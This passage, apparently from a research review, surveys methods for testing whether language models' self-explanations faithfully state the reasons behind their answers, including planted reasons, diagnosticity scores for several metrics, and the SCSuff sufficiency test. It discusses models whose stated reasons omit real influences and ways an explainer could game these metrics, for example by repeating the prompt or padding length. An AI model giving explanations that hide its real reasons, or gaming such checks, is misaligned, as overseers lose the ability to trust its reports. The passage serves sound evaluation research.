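| Blaming a cue always or never | Use the G-mean, or the correlation between influence and mention | Errors about anything other than the cue |
| Recognizing only familiar cues | Test new kinds of cue, and natural behaviours such as those CHIVE investigates | Influences unlike any in the tests |

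Checks for omissions are easy to get wrong. An explanation that repeats the entire prompt always passes Atanasova and colleagues' test for unmentioned insertions. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) use the correlation that Cheah and colleagues later adopted. Under this measure, repeating the prompt scores zero because it mentions harmless insertions as often as influential ones.

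Their comparison of 62 models shows why explanation length needs monitoring even with this repair. A longer explanation mentions more of the words that mattered but also more that didn't, so an explainer can trade omissions for false mentions by changing the length, without learning anything about the model. They found that differences in length could often account for the gap between models that follow instructions and models that imitate human explanations, but larger models did score consistently better. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* extends the analysis to 75 models. Anyone comparing two explainers should get short and long explanations from each and compare them at the same rate of false mentions.

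Vague explanations are hard to catch when the tests come from the explanation itself. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) derives predictions from each explanation and checks them on new situations. It notes that an explanation stating a few simple behaviours may face easier tests than one describing a broad policy, so it reports how informative each explanation is alongside its accuracy. A developer can also give every explainer the same test cases, so that a vague rule such as "be safe" doesn't determine what it is tested on.

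*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) avoids vague wording by making models pick their three most important factors from a fixed list of field names. One test removes a factor and measures how often the output changes. The other keeps that factor, removes the other changeable information, and measures how often the output stays the same. The paper runs both tests on every factor, including those the model didn't cite. The models' rankings agreed only partly with the measured effects, and their top three did not reliably include the three strongest factors on either test. Without tests of the uncited factors, a model that named three minor but real influences would have looked faithful.

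### Models whose reasons are known

All these checks infer a model's reasons from its behaviour, so a developer also needs evidence that the checks work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this an "open validation problem", since different proxies for faithfulness can lead to different conclusions. One way to test a check is to plant a reason in a model, write one explanation that gives that reason and one that doesn't, and see which the check scores higher.

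Testing an explanation against a known reason requires knowing the model's reason, not just the reason for the correct label. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) tests explanations of pain detection against a pain score calculated from six facial movements with a fixed formula. This test usefully supplements two other scores that closely mirror the training objective. But the formula determines only the labels, and a model could learn to predict them from something else in the face.

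Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give a model a known reason for its answer by changing the facts it works with. They give one version of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France and another the false fact that London is. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" correctly explains the first version's answer but not the second's. They supply the false facts in the prompt in the main experiments and edit the model's weights in a further one.

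They score each metric by its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the true explanation gets the higher score

They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, and no metric beat the 0.5 expected from random choice on every task with both models. The table gives results on two tasks for CC-SHAP and the metrics that alter a chain of thought. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

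| Metric | Checking facts, Qwen-2.5-7B | Checking facts, Gemma-2-9B | Counting objects, Qwen-2.5-7B | Counting objects, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

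The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots identified the true explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma on the same task. A developer who validated it on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would often have chosen the false explanation. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric, with scores significantly above 0.5 in five of eight measurements, but those scores were still low. Results did not clearly improve with model size in tests of models with up to 72 billion parameters.

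The results for two other metrics look much worse than they are. Random word insertions scored 0.000 everywhere and forward simulation never exceeded 0.077, but both metrics give yes-or-no verdicts, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a miss. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots metric to yes-or-no verdicts, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.008. The design also produces ties because both explanations in a pair support the same answer. A simulator can therefore predict that answer equally well from either, just as it can from the honest and the silent explainer. Neither explanation would be expected to mention an adjective that someone inserted at random.

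These scores therefore don't count against edits that bear on the stated reason. Asking the model whether Berlin is the capital of France would be enough to distinguish the two explanations, because only one of them predicts a "yes". Removing the suggestion in the running case has the same advantage over inserting a random word.

Planting a reason can also fail. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the true explanation than to the false one. The models almost always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on a task about analogies between capital cities, perhaps because the new facts conflicted with well-known ones. CC-SHAP's very different scores on that task, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma with a chain of thought, are weak evidence about CC-SHAP if the models never adopted the planted reasons. A developer who plants a reason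 has to confirm that the model adopted it before grading anything against it.

### A test that needs no planted cue

Planted reasons can't reveal influences nobody planted. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, offer a test that doesn't require anyone to name a suspected cue. They ask whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the model's output. Their measure, SCSuff, works as follows:

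1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The same model reads the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers these new inputs.
4. The test compares the new answers with the original one. If they vary, the explanation left out something that mattered.

Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. It then generates other applicants with low incomes. If it approves loans for some of them, low income can't be the whole reason.

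SCSuff agreed with tests that remove a particular cue where such tests were possible. The explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. Nguyen and colleagues consider the conditions favourable because the model itself judged which inputs its explanation covered. They could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activations, which might eventually let developers identify poor explanations without running the whole test.

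Whether an explanation is sufficient provably depends on which inputs are possible. If a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population and insufficient for another. For example, "low income" accounts for every refusal of a low-income applicant in a town where everyone with a low income lives in a rejected district, but not in a town where people with low incomes live everywhere. A sufficiency score therefore needs a description of the inputs used to compute it, and the applicants the model treats as typical may differ from those a bank sees.

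SCSuff would probably be a poor target to train on by itself, because an explainer could game it. The explanation "the answer is B" would lead the model to write other questions with the answer B, so its answers would hardly vary. An explanation that repeated the whole input would leave the model almost nothing to vary. SCSuff is more useful as a final test of an explainer trained on another target, alongside a comparison with texts that only leak the answer.

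### How far planted influences represent natural ones

Researchers plant influences that are easy to study. A professor's opinion, for example, is a single phrase that points to one answer and is easy to delete. Natural influences may be spread across a prompt, depend on one another, or be impossible to edit without changing something else. Hase and Potts's training on cues didn't help with general edits, so results on planted cues may apply mainly to other planted cues.

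Planting an influence can also make it unusually easy to detect, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect is true of trained-in quirks. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of their explanations themselves to make sure the explanations emphasized the planted fact. When the models wrote their own, they often failed to mention that fact on the analogy and counting tasks, and the metrics generally scored lower.

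Frequency matters too. Take an explainer that flags 80% of the answers a cue influenced and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| Share of answers the cue influenced | True flags per 1,000 answers | False flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in balanced test data | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The explainer performs equally well in both rows, with a G-mean of 85%. But a user who learned to trust its admissions on balanced data would find most of them false where real influences are rare. A developer should recalculate the share of false admissions for the setting where people will read the explanations.

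Failing on planted cases is more informative than passing. An explainer that can't report a single phrase with a large, confirmed effect is unlikely to do better on influences that are weaker and harder to isolate. One that passes should then face a harder test, on behaviour that nobody planted. Such tests need fewer cases than training does. A CHIVE investigation costs one to two dollars, so 500 natural cases would cost at most about $1,000 in model fees before filtering, which might leave far fewer usable cases.
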